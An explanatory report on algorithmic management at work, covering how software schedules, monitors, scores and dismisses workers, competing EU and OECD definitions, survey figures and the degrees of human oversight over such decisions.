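# Algorithmic management at work: what it is, what it decides and how humans oversee it

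## What is algorithmic management?

Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without artificial intelligence (AI), to automate or support tasks that human managers have traditionally done. The software may assign deliveries to riders, write the rota for a shop, time a warehouse worker from one shelf to the next or score the tone of a call-centre conversation. In some workplaces a manager reads the output and decides what to do, while in others it takes effect before anyone has looked at it.

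An algorithm is a set of rules for solving a problem step by step. *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* (Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, 2022) counts cooking recipes and bureaucratic procedures among the algorithms that people have used for centuries. Algorithmic management uses algorithms that computers run on digital data.

### Origin of the term

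Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015), in *Working with Machines*, introduced the term "algorithmic management" in a study of Uber and Lyft, two American companies whose apps match drivers with passengers. They applied it to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them in practice. They interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' forum posts and the companies' announcements.

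Three features of the apps did work that a dispatcher or supervisor might otherwise have done. One sent each ride request to a driver, usually the nearest, who had 15 seconds to accept it. Another shaded the areas of the map where high demand had pushed up fares, so that drivers would move there. The third tracked each driver's average passenger rating and share of requests accepted, and drivers who did badly on these could face a review or immediately lose access to the app. These features let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds of drivers.

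The drivers were not told why they received a particular request, and Lee and colleagues found that this affected whether they cooperated. One driver suspected a GPS error and turned down a distant passenger, because three other drivers seemed to be waiting close by. Another drove 17 miles to a pick-up without complaint, knowing that few drivers were out. The study was small, and 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time, so it is weak evidence of how people respond when their whole livelihood depends on such a system.

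The practice predates the term "algorithmic management". Baiocco and colleagues trace it to bureaucracy, in which officials apply formal rules impersonally, and to Frederick Taylor's "scientific management". Taylor analysed factory jobs task by task, standardised them and moved control of the work from workers to managers. A bureaucracy needs layers of managers to apply its rules, but software can apply them itself, which leaves less for junior and middle managers to do.

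### From platforms to ordinary workplaces

Ride-hailing and food-delivery companies are digital labour platforms, which match workers with customers through an app or website, and they built their operations around software from the start. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that Uber was never a taxi company with conventional employment relationships to convert. An ordinary employer already has supervisors, contracts and habits, and usually has to pay an outside vendor for software, so it tends to hand managerial tasks to software a few at a time. Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025), in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, attribute the spread of algorithmic management to cheaper technology, more plentiful data and the COVID-19 pandemic, when employers wanted software to coordinate and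 monitor people working from home.

Warehouses have taken algorithmic management furthest. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021) reviews studies of Amazon warehouses where a handheld scanner shows workers which item to fetch, which route to take and how much time they have. In shops, a program called Kronos produces rotas from staff records, customer numbers and the weather. Office examples include Genome, a tool at the Canadian health consultancy Klick Health, which learns how long tasks usually take and alerts team leaders when a project falls behind.

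In call centres in the late 1990s, programs already routed calls and set the pace of work, but supervisors still judged performance. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) describes AI as now central to this too. In the British telecoms and finance call centres it discusses, 81.3 per cent of survey respondents faced constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates a speaker's mood. Union representatives said the resulting scores could change variable pay by up to 40 per cent.

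The effects of algorithmic management on a single worker can be hard to separate from other causes. KERA News, in *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), reported on Yves Valerus, a telephone interpreter in Brooklyn. In 2025 her steady full-time week was replaced by short, unpredictable hours, and her pay fell by almost 20 per cent. Her employer had introduced new scheduling software, but its business had also declined, and it is impossible to tell from her case alone how much of the loss each caused.

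When Wood wrote in 2021, there was no large representative research on the subject, and most of the detailed evidence came from case studies of platforms and warehouses. Surveys have since filled part of the gap. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries, which found that software allocated the working time of 24 per cent of workers. The Joint Research Centre's brief on the same survey, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), reports that 21 per cent of workers had tasks allocated automatically.

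Surveys of employers produce much higher figures, mainly because they count any firm that has at least one tool. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States have one, as do 79 per cent on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

### How a system works

An algorithmic management system first needs data. In an Amazon warehouse in Italy that Wood describes, workers scan their identity badges at the start of a shift and then scan every product they take from a shelf. The scans give a time for each item and show gaps when someone took a break or went to the toilet. Elsewhere, the data come from GPS, customer ratings, keystrokes or recorded calls. Anything that leaves no digital trace, such as ten minutes spent helping a new colleague, is left out unless somebody records it.

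A rule or a model then turns the data into something a manager could use: a score, a ranking, a schedule. The rule may be a simple formula. Foodora, a food-delivery company, ranked its riders in Germany on six measures, which Wood reports with their weights:

- weekend shifts after 8 p.m.: 30 per cent
- average weekly hours: 25 per cent
- failures to turn up: 25 per cent
- deviation in orders per hour: 10 per cent
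- late log-ins: 5 per cent
- experience with the company: 5 per cent

A formula like this doesn't require AI, and anyone who can see it can challenge it. More than half of the weight is based on when and how long a rider worked. A parent who could not work on weekend evenings would start at a disadvantage, however fast they delivered.

With a learned model, people instead choose the goal and supply past examples, and the computer infers which features go with which result. A hiring model, for instance, may compare new applicants with the people a company hired before. Amazon tried a recruiting tool of this kind, which drew on ten years of CVs from a mostly male industry. Jarrahi and colleagues recount that the company abandoned it because it did not rank applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The model had picked up the pattern from the CVs without anyone writing a rule against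 women. Baiocco and colleagues warn that even the people who run a learned system may not know the specific rules it applies. Riso and colleagues consider fixed rules relatively transparent and easier to audit, though that helps workers only if the employer lets them see the rules.

Finally, the system either shows its output to a manager or acts on it directly. Foodora's ranking sorted riders into three groups. The top group could book shifts from Monday, the middle group from Tuesday and the bottom group from Wednesday, by which time the good shifts might have gone. Percolata, a scheduling program for shops, can also assign staff automatically, but Wood notes that store managers often prefer to take its forecasts of customer demand and write the rota themselves. Jarrahi and colleagues treat this last step as a separate choice by the organisation. An employer can buy software that calculates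 rotas and still have a manager check them before they take effect.

### An example: the parcel depot

In a hypothetical parcel depot with 200 workers, software draws up the rota and makes 12,000 assignments a day, each giving one worker their next task. It also scores every worker once a week and flags the lowest-scoring 5 per cent, ten people, for possible dismissal.

People could review some of these outputs much more closely than others. A supervisor who spent one minute on each task assignment would need 200 hours to check a single day's worth. Spending an hour on each flagged worker would take ten hours a week, which a depot of this size could manage if it wanted to. Mistakes in flagging are also more serious, since a bad flag may lead to someone losing their job, while a bad assignment may only waste a few minutes.

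The assignments can affect the scores, though. If the score depends on speed, a worker whom the software keeps sending to the heaviest parcels may end up among the ten lowest scorers without having done anything wrong. A manager who looks only at the list would not see the assignments that put the worker there. A place on the list also does not prove that someone works badly, because there would still be a lowest 5 per cent if all 200 workers doubled their speed.

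### Four degrees of automation

Wood classifies management systems by how much the software decides, using a six-level scale that he adapted from a classification of self-driving vehicles. The scale runs from management entirely by people to a system that no manager could overrule. He places Amazon's logistics in the middle, because the software there needs managers to step in at critical moments, and platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo higher up, because their software can apparently run without them.

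Baiocco and colleagues argue that no real system reaches the top of this scale. Even on the most automated platforms, people design and maintain the algorithms, fix faults and deal with unforeseen cases. They would reduce the scale to three practical levels (no automation, assistance, and a mixture of partial and conditional automation) and keep full automation only as a theoretical category.

They are right about management as a whole, but a worker usually deals with the system one decision at a time, and a decision can go through with no human involvement even in a company with many managers. For single decisions, a scale of four degrees is more useful: the software informs, recommends, acts unless a person objects, or acts alone. Here is how each would treat the ten flagged workers at the depot.

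| Degree | What the software does | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows the manager the scores, with the ten lowest marked | The ten keep their jobs |
| Recommends | Proposes that the manager dismiss the ten | The ten keep their jobs |
| Acts unless a person objects | Schedules the ten dismissals for Friday and lets the manager cancel any of them before then | The ten lose their jobs |
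| Acts alone | Issues the ten dismissals as soon as it has calculated the scores | The ten lose their jobs |

A manager can stop a dismissal both when a system "recommends" it and when the system "acts unless a person objects", but if the manager is busy or absent, the dismissal goes ahead only in the second case. Wood cites a press report of an American Amazon warehouse that worked in this second way. Its system generated terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors, although they could intervene. "Acts alone" means that nobody takes part before the decision takes effect, though someone may still reverse it afterwards. One British warehouse came close to this when it texted workers on the morning of a shift to confirm or cancel it based on their productivity the day before.

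The degree of automation a system is designed to have can differ from the degree it has in practice. Scores and recommendations are decision support, which means a person should weigh them before deciding. Yet Wood found studies of warehouses in which supervisors trusted the rankings greatly and seldom used their own discretion. If the depot's manager signs all ten proposals every week without reading them, a system that only recommends has the same results as one that acts alone. Baiocco and colleagues observe that when a system is opaque, it can be impossible to know whether an algorithm or a human boss made a decision, and very difficult to contest it.

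With a system like the depot's, an employer can have a person decide whether to use it, monitor it while it runs, review its output before each decision, or hear complaints afterwards. Each role protects workers from different harms. For example, someone who can remove a name from the list of ten may have no power over how the software makes the list.

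## Which systems count as algorithmic management?

The depot's software would count as algorithmic management under almost any definition, because it draws up rotas, assigns tasks and picks people for possible dismissal. Much other workplace software, such as a clock that records when people arrive or a spreadsheet that works out their bonuses, counts under some definitions but not others. The definition matters to workers because a law protects them only from the systems it covers. It also affects what is known about the subject, because surveys that use different definitions produce very different figures.

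### The main definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic research, uses one of the broadest definitions. It includes software that only partly automates a managerial task, and software that collects data about workers without processing the data. The software may use AI but doesn't have to, according to *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the full study of the OECD's survey.

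Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, have proposed two definitions. In 2022, Baiocco and colleagues defined algorithmic management as the use of "computer-programmed procedures" to coordinate labour in an organisation. Under this definition, a system must use an algorithm to process data, and its purpose must be to coordinate people's work. To identify the tasks involved, they drew on Henri Fayol, an early management theorist who in 1916 divided management into planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling.

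In 2025, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues described algorithmic management as the use of digital technologies, with or without AI, to automate the management and coordination of a workforce. They treated digital monitoring, the systematic collection of data about work and workers, separately. In their survey, software that only monitored workers did not count as algorithmic management.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, has a chapter called "Algorithmic management" but no definition of the phrase. Article 2 defines two kinds of system instead:

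- An automated monitoring system carries out or supports the electronic monitoring, supervision or evaluation of people's performance, or of what they do in the work environment.
- An automated decision-making system takes or supports decisions that significantly affect them. The Directive's examples include decisions on hiring, work assignments, earnings, safety, working time, training, promotion and the closing of an account.

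The Directive's list includes the organisation of work assignments, so the depot's software would qualify if the depot were a digital labour platform, even though any one of the depot's 12,000 daily task assignments might seem too trivial to affect anyone significantly.

The Directive applies only to platforms, so it does not cover an ordinary depot. Part of the test for being a platform is using an algorithmic management system, so a courier company whose dispatchers phoned every rider, with no such software, would also fall outside it. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the necessary laws.

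The European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (17 December 2025) recommends extending these terms to every worker and employer in the EU. It would define algorithmic management as automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems, as the Directive defines them. The resolution is a request to the European Commission, which would have to propose the law, and Parliament asked it to assess the likely effects first. According to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management in early December 2026.

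The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead regulates a technology across many fields, including employment. *AI Survey 2026* (2026), from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, uses the Act's definition of an AI system, which begins with "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

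Being an AI system isn't enough to bring a tool under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It must usually also appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The entry on employment covers AI intended for:

- recruiting and selecting people, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates
- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, or promotion or termination
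- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour at work

### Three choices that set the boundary

These definitions differ mainly on whether the system must use AI, whether it must make decisions itself, and whether monitoring is enough.

Only the AI Act is limited to systems that use AI, so, as the OECD notes, it covers only some algorithmic management tools. Suppose the depot calculates its weekly score with a fixed formula, 70 per cent for parcels per hour and 30 per cent for punctuality. People wrote the formula, so the Act would not apply, even though the ten lowest scorers may lose their jobs. If the depot replaced the formula with a model trained on records of past dismissals, the Act would apply, even if the model picked the same ten people.

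The definitions agree more closely on who decides. The OECD accepts partial automation, and the Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions. Baiocco and colleagues include software that only assists a manager, though they concede that it does not, strictly speaking, automate management. Including it is sensible, because a definition limited to automatic decisions would be easy to evade. For example, the depot could put its software outside the definition by having a manager sign each proposed dismissal, even without reading it.

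The AI Act also covers recommendations, but a system on the Annex III list can avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk and does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. Software that sorted the depot's incoming sick notes into folders might qualify for this exception. The exception never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate people's performance at work, so an AI system that scored the depot's workers would still be high-risk.

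Definitions differ most on whether monitoring counts. The OECD includes tools that only record data, and the Directive puts monitoring systems in their own category. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues separate monitoring from algorithmic management, but they expect to find the two together because algorithms need data and employers who collect a lot of digital data have a reason to process it with algorithms. They also count data collection as monitoring only if someone analyses the data and uses the results to influence the people being monitored, so they would exclude a log that nobody opens, while the OECD would include it.

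The European Parliament's recommendations leave it unclear whether monitoring systems count if they play no part in decisions about workers. The proposed definition includes everything the Directive counts as a monitoring system, but the description of the law's aim refers to systems "used to take or to support decisions". If that phrase limits the definition, a camera system would count only if its recordings were used in decisions about workers. The Commission would have to settle this when drafting a law.

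### Five test cases

The table applies the definitions to five common tools. The fourth column leaves out the Directive's restriction to platforms, as Parliament has proposed. The last column shows whether the AI Act would treat the tool as a high-risk employment system.

| Tool | OECD | Joint Research Centre (2025) | Directive's terms, for all workers | AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic time clock | Yes | No, monitoring only | Yes, as a monitoring system | No, not AI |
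| Spreadsheet bonus formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, it supports decisions on earnings | No, not AI |
| Rota optimiser | Yes | Yes | Yes, it affects working time | Depends on how it works |
| CV-ranking model | Yes, but outside the OECD's survey | Yes | Yes, it supports decisions on recruitment | Yes |
| General chatbot asked to draft an appraisal | Probably | Unclear | Yes, if the appraisal informs a decision on pay or promotion | Usually not |

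Linking a time clock to other software can change which definitions it meets. If the depot linked its clock to the payroll so that five minutes' lateness automatically cost a worker 15 minutes' pay, the combined system would be making a decision about earnings, and so would meet the Joint Research Centre's definition too. The AI Act still would not apply, because a person chose the penalty and the software only carried it out.

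The rota optimiser is harder to classify under the AI Act. It is probably an AI system if it learns from past orders how many staff each shift will need, but probably not if programmers wrote all its rules, such as a minimum rest period and a maximum wage bill. Even if it is an AI system, the allocation part of Annex III covers only tasks assigned according to individual behaviour or traits. An optimiser that gave the best shifts to last month's fastest workers would fit that description. One that only matched available people to expected parcels might fall outside Annex III, unless setting someone's hours counts as a decision affecting the terms of their work.

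Survey questions can leave out systems that a broad definition includes, such as the CV-ranking model. The model meets the OECD's definition because choosing whom to hire is traditionally a manager's task, but the 15 uses in the OECD's survey all concern people already at work. A firm that used algorithms only to rank job applicants would therefore appear in the results as having no algorithmic management. The AI Act is narrower in most respects but explicitly includes recruitment.

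Whether the chatbot counts depends on whether a definition classifies software by its purpose or by its use. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues observe that general-purpose systems can manage workers and collect data about them, whether or not anyone intended this. The Directive's terms depend on how a system is used. If a manager pastes a year of notes into a chatbot, edits the draft appraisal it produces and bases a pay rise on it, the chatbot has supported a decision about earnings.

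Annex III instead depends on an AI system's intended purpose, which its supplier normally sets. A chatbot sold for general writing does not become an appraisal tool because one manager uses it to appraise staff. But an employer that made the chatbot its official appraisal system could take on the supplier's legal responsibilities.

### How the definition changes the count

According to the European Parliament, between one-quarter and 80 per cent of EU companies use at least one form of algorithmic management. The low figure matches the European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025), which covers the period up to September 2023. Parliament quotes the study's wording that "it can be argued that over one-quarter of companies" use algorithmic management, which reads more like an estimate than a direct count. The high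 figure is close to the OECD's result for Europe.

Two other surveys complicate the comparison. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked workers about their own jobs. Parliament cites it, as does *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey. In October 2026 the Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a short opinion poll that surveyed small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* and dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) reported its results.

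| Source | Whom the figure describes | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms in six countries, according to over 6,000 mid-level managers | At least one of 15 uses | US 90%; four European countries 79% on average; Japan 40% |
| European Commission study | EU companies | Any algorithmic management | Over 25% |
| Working Conditions Survey, cited by the European Parliament | EU workers | A computer program monitors performance | 26.5% |
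| The same | EU workers | A computer system allocates tasks | 27.4% |
| Working Conditions Survey, analysed by Eurofound | EU employees only | A program monitors performance; allocates tasks; sets hours | 19%; 18%; 10% |
| Joint Research Centre survey, reported by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues | EU workers | Software allocates working time | 24% |
| Flash Eurobarometer, reported by The Brussels Times | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU firms | Use of AI or algorithmic management | 42% |

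Of the OECD's 15 uses, four involve instructing workers, seven monitoring them and four evaluating them. They range from recording working time to sanctioning poor performance, so a bakery that only logs its staff's hours electronically counts as an adopter, as does a warehouse that uses software for all 15. The OECD attributes its high adoption figures to the breadth of its definition.

That explanation works less well for the United States than for Japan. More than three-quarters of American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools, so the American figure would have stayed above 75 per cent if the OECD had required ten. Most Japanese adopters used only one type of tool, and a stricter threshold would have removed many of them from the count.

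The OECD's European figure would be high even without monitoring tools such as time clocks. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had tools to instruct workers, so leaving out monitoring would have lowered the figure from 79 per cent to no less than 69. If the OECD had counted only tools that evaluate workers, the figure would have been 35 per cent.

In the survey by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, conducted by telephone in late 2024 and early 2025, digital monitoring of working hours was more common than software allocation of working time, affecting 37 per cent of workers against 24 per cent. The share of workers who count as algorithmically managed depends heavily on the definition. A definition that required every form of monitoring and algorithmic management the researchers identified would cover only about 2 per cent of workers. One that required any single form of either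 would cover roughly 61 per cent, since 6 per cent used no digital tools at work and 33 per cent used them without being subject to either practice.

Counting firms instead of workers also makes a large difference. If the depot used software to schedule only its 20 night-shift workers, an employer survey would record one adopter, while a survey of all 200 workers would find that software scheduled 10 per cent of them. Real surveys also show higher rates for firms than for workers. In an earlier Joint Research Centre survey, described by Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues, about one in five German workers and one in three Spanish workers were subject to at least one automated management system. The OECD found adoption by 78 per cent of firms in both countries. The surveys were done at different times and asked different questions, so counting firms instead of workers cannot explain the whole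 gap.

Workers may also be unaware of some systems. The European Parliament cites polling in which fewer than half of employed people said their employer had informed them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers said they had done so. A worker can report that a scanner assigns the next task but may not know that software ranks everyone on the shift. Managers should know more, though a mid-level manager in a large firm may not know what other departments use.

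The two sets of figures from the Working Conditions Survey are difficult to reconcile. Eurofound's figure for monitoring is 19 per cent, while Parliament's is 26.5 per cent. Eurofound counts only employees, but leaving out the self-employed cannot plausibly explain the gap. If one worker in seven is self-employed, roughly the EU proportion, computer programs would have to monitor the performance of about 70 per cent of self-employed people to produce that difference. The two calculations probably also differ in some other way, such as which answers they count as a yes. Until that is clear, it would be unwise to treat either number as the true share.

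The Eurobarometer's 42 per cent is the least useful figure for this purpose, because it combines algorithmic management with AI of any kind. Its definition of algorithmic management was also broad, covering systems with or without AI and tools that either recommend or decide, according to dpa-AFX. The most common use among adopters was customer service (mentioned by 47 per cent), which need not involve managing anyone.

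According to The Brussels Times, 36 per cent of adopters used the tools to monitor performance and productivity, and 30 per cent used them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. These are roughly 15 and 13 per cent of all the companies surveyed, so between 15 and 28 per cent of them used the tools for at least one of these purposes, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The poll left out the largest companies, where Parliament reports that computer monitoring of workers is more common.

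### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

The main argument for a broad definition is that simple software can do serious harm. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling in which a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully penalised riders by reducing their access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A company could apply such a rule by counting absences in a spreadsheet, and the depot could find its lowest-scoring 5 per cent by sorting a column. If the law covered only AI, an employer could also avoid it by replacing a machine-learning model with a cruder formula, which might treat workers no better.

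Social Europe similarly argues that there are gaps between existing laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in ordinary workplaces, but an employer can handle personal data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. None of the three laws, the GDPR, the Directive and the AI Act, covers every algorithmic management tool that a conventional employer might use.

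A broad definition, however, covers a lot of ordinary office software. The European Parliament acknowledges that algorithmic management is often part of software a company already has. A small firm could come under the rules because its payroll program calculates overtime, even if it never chose to manage workers by algorithm. Parliament says that obligations should be proportionate to the employer's size and resources and to the risk. In the Eurobarometer, 49 per cent of companies named legal uncertainty as an obstacle to using AI and algorithmic management. A definition that left companies unsure whether their spreadsheets were covered would probably add to that uncertainty.

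A broad category also groups systems that seem to affect workers differently. Eurofound found that performance monitoring had the most consistent association with poorer health and well-being, while automated task allocation had the weakest association with job strain. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found more stress and less autonomy among workers subject to both physical monitoring and algorithmic direction, but no significant disadvantage with some other combinations. These are associations, and employers may monitor workers more in jobs that are already stressful. Still, they are a good reason to report each practice separately in surveys instead of giving one combined adoption rate.

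In law, the objection about office software is mostly that trivial tools would be subject to heavy duties. Lawmakers can address this by tying the duties to the effect of a decision, as the Directive does with its test of whether a decision "significantly" affects someone. That test would cover a spreadsheet used to select people for dismissal but not one used to plan an office party. Requiring a system to use AI would be a poor substitute, because it would exclude the dismissal spreadsheet.

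Monitoring is a harder case because the Directive's definition of a monitoring system contains no such test. Applied to all workers, the definition would cover every electronic time clock, including those used only to pay people correctly. Clocks used only for pay could reasonably be left out until someone uses their records to make decisions about workers. But by then the employer would already hold the data, and could start using them to rank people without installing anything the workers would notice.

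## Which employment decisions do these systems make or support?

Employers use algorithmic management at every stage of a job, from choosing whom to interview to deciding whom to dismiss. According to Riso and colleagues' summary, the European Commission's study divides algorithmic management into eight functions. The table below uses the same list, except that it separates scheduling from task allocation and includes instructions in task allocation.

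| Function | Data that go in | What the software computes | What comes out | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | CVs, application forms, test results | How well each applicant matches the job | A ranking or shortlist | Advises a recruiter, though some filters reject people directly |
| Scheduling | Expected demand, staff availability, sometimes past performance | How many people each shift needs and who could work it | A rota, or an order in which people book shifts | Varies: managers may edit a rota, but booking rules apply directly |
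| Task allocation and instruction | Orders, locations, who is free | The best match between tasks and workers | The next task, route or target time | Takes effect directly |
| Monitoring | Scans, GPS, keystrokes, calls | Speeds, gaps and departures from a norm | A dashboard or an alert | Informs a manager or prompts the worker |
| Evaluation | Monitoring records, targets, customer ratings | A score, rank or prediction | An appraisal or leaderboard | Advises a manager, but often applies directly on platforms |
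| Pay and rewards | Hours, output, ratings, demand | A rate, bonus or penalty | A payment, points or a prize | Often takes effect directly once someone has set the formula |
| Training and promotion | Job histories, skills records, appraisals | Gaps in skills, or likely future performance | A suggested course or candidate | Advises a manager |
| Discipline and dismissal | Scores, absences, breaches of rules | Whether someone has crossed a threshold | A warning, a flag or a closed account | Advises a manager, but may apply directly on platforms |

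Most current systems assist managers without fully automating their decisions, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). Task allocation is the main exception in ordinary workplaces, because nobody could approve thousands of assignments a day individually. Platforms automate more types of employment decisions, sometimes including dismissal.

### Recruitment, scheduling and task allocation

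Recruitment software compares applications with what the employer wants. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research on how employers use algorithms to control workers, describes hiring platforms that collect applicants' work history and availability and give them long personality and skills tests. A person often makes the final choice, but a recruiter who reads only the 20 highest-ranked of 500 applications rejects the other 480 on the software's ranking alone.

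Platforms can take on workers with hardly any human involvement. Kumar and Narayanan (2026), in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 other stakeholders in India's ride-hailing, delivery and home-service industries. They report that workers can sign up through an app and start earning within hours, a process that once took days.

Scheduling software usually forecasts how many people the employer will need and when, then assigns the available staff within limits such as rest periods and the wage budget. Some employers also factor in workers' performance. Riso and colleagues report that 7 per cent of workers in the Joint Research Centre's EU survey said a system could automatically cancel their shifts because of their performance ratings.

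These systems also allocate tasks from minute to minute. Riso and colleagues describe a study of two Swedish logistics companies where managers used to hand out lists of orders to collect, but workers now get detailed instructions through a handheld device. Across the EU, 10 per cent of workers receive automated instructions, and an automatic system sets the working speed of 5 per cent.

Some systems give workers advice instead of orders, though ignoring the advice can be risky. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company whose software recommended which customers its salespeople should target. The salespeople could not see the reasons for the recommendations, which often conflicted with their own judgement. Because they earned commission, many only pretended to follow the recommendations, and the company eventually fired many of them.

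### Monitoring, evaluation and pay

Monitoring software can record work in great detail. Fleet systems collect a lorry driver's speed, location, braking, lane departures, idling time and fuel use. Kellogg and colleagues cite an estimate that the delivery company UPS could save almost $15 million if each driver saved just one minute a day.

Evaluation software combines these records, often with other people's opinions, into a score or rank. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" rating, based on reviews by managers, colleagues and clients, and on whether the contractor met budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher ratings got better access to new projects.

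Other systems predict what someone will do. A consulting firm in the same review used an algorithm to identify employees likely to leave. A prediction like this could harm someone who has no plans to leave, for example if a manager stops offering them training.

Pay software applies a formula to hours, output, ratings or current demand. Some Indian apps show workers their earnings in real time, but Kumar and Narayanan heard about sudden changes to pay rates and penalties that could take a week's income. The workers they interviewed saw the app as their manager but believed that human teams controlled its rules. They were partly right, because people choose the formula even when software calculates every payment.

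### Training, promotion and dismissal

There is less evidence on training and promotion. Kellogg and colleagues describe a company that estimated its employees' expertise from their CVs, job histories and records of their work. They also cite models that predict who needs training by comparing employees' skills with the demands of their jobs. Tools like these support decisions, but someone still has to offer the course or the promotion.

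Disciplinary software usually checks whether a score or count has crossed a threshold. In one large warehouse, a scanner program calculated a score for each worker from events such as lateness and searches in the wrong bin. If a worker's score stayed too low, the program alerted a manager so the manager could redirect the worker.

Platforms can remove workers without a manager's involvement, and some do so automatically when a worker's ratings fall below a set level. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, has closed the accounts of people who regularly bid for projects without winning any. Courts have had to consider how much humans take part in such removals, notably in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

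### Two ways to classify the functions

The OECD groups its 15 uses by the manager's task: instruction, monitoring or evaluation. Kellogg and colleagues look instead at how an employer gets workers to do what it wants. They adopt the economist Richard Edwards's division of control into direction, evaluation and discipline, and find two algorithmic mechanisms for each:

- **Direction** works by *restricting*, which means letting workers see only some information or take only some actions, and by *recommending* the choices that the employer prefers.
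- **Evaluation** works by *recording* detailed data about work, often in real time, and by *rating* people with scores, rankings or predictions.
- **Discipline** works by *replacing* underperforming workers rapidly or even automatically, and by *rewarding* the behaviour that the employer wants, sometimes with features borrowed from games.

The next table matches both classifications to the eight functions.

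| Function | OECD uses | Mechanisms in Kellogg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | None | Replacing, if the recruits are substitutes |
| Scheduling | Allocate work schedules | Restricting |
| Task allocation and instruction | Allocate activities; assign clients; give task instructions | Restricting, recommending |
| Monitoring | Track completion of work, working time, speed, communications, location, fatigue, and health and safety | Recording |
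| Evaluation | Set targets; keep a leaderboard | Rating |
| Pay and rewards | Reward good performance | Rewarding |
| Training and promotion | None specifically | Rating; rewarding, if promotion is the reward |
| Discipline and dismissal | Sanction poor performance | Replacing |

The classifications differ most on rewards and sanctions, which the OECD counts as evaluation and Kellogg and colleagues count as discipline. Separating discipline from evaluation is useful because a low score may have no consequences for a worker until a person or program acts on it.

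The OECD's survey of managers found that employers use software to instruct and monitor workers much more often than to evaluate them. In the four European countries surveyed, 69 per cent of firms had tools to instruct workers, 67 per cent had tools to monitor them and 35 per cent had tools to evaluate them. The share with evaluation tools ranged from 27 per cent in Italy to 40 per cent in France. In Japan, 25 per cent of firms had tools for instruction, 32 per cent for monitoring and 11 per cent for evaluation. American firms used all three kinds heavily.

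Across all six countries, 23 per cent of firms had tools to reward good performance and 14 per cent had tools to sanction poor performance. The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and talks between them may help explain why firms adopt the more consequential tools less often.

The 14 per cent figure probably understates how often software influences discipline. The parcel depot, for example, could have no sanctioning tool but use its monitoring software to list the slowest workers and then call them to disciplinary meetings. The OECD also counts tools that only partly automate sanctions, so a firm included in the figure may still leave every final decision to a manager.

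### Work rates in Amazon warehouses

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) describe in detail how these functions fit together. They followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 people, none of them managers, from 16 American warehouses. The researchers did not work inside the warehouses, so the thresholds they report come from workers, and may vary between sites.

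As in the Italian warehouse described earlier, scans link each item to a worker and show how long it took. The system turns these times into an hourly rate. Workers in the online communities said Amazon expected new pickers, who fetch items from storage, to collect more than 200 items an hour, or more than one every 18 seconds. They mentioned a rate of 420 for peak season, or about one every nine seconds.

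Workers who miss the rate may face discipline or dismissal. The system also records "time off task" when a few minutes pass without a scan, and a manager may ask the worker to explain the gap. One interviewee said that more than two hours off task would lead to instant dismissal.

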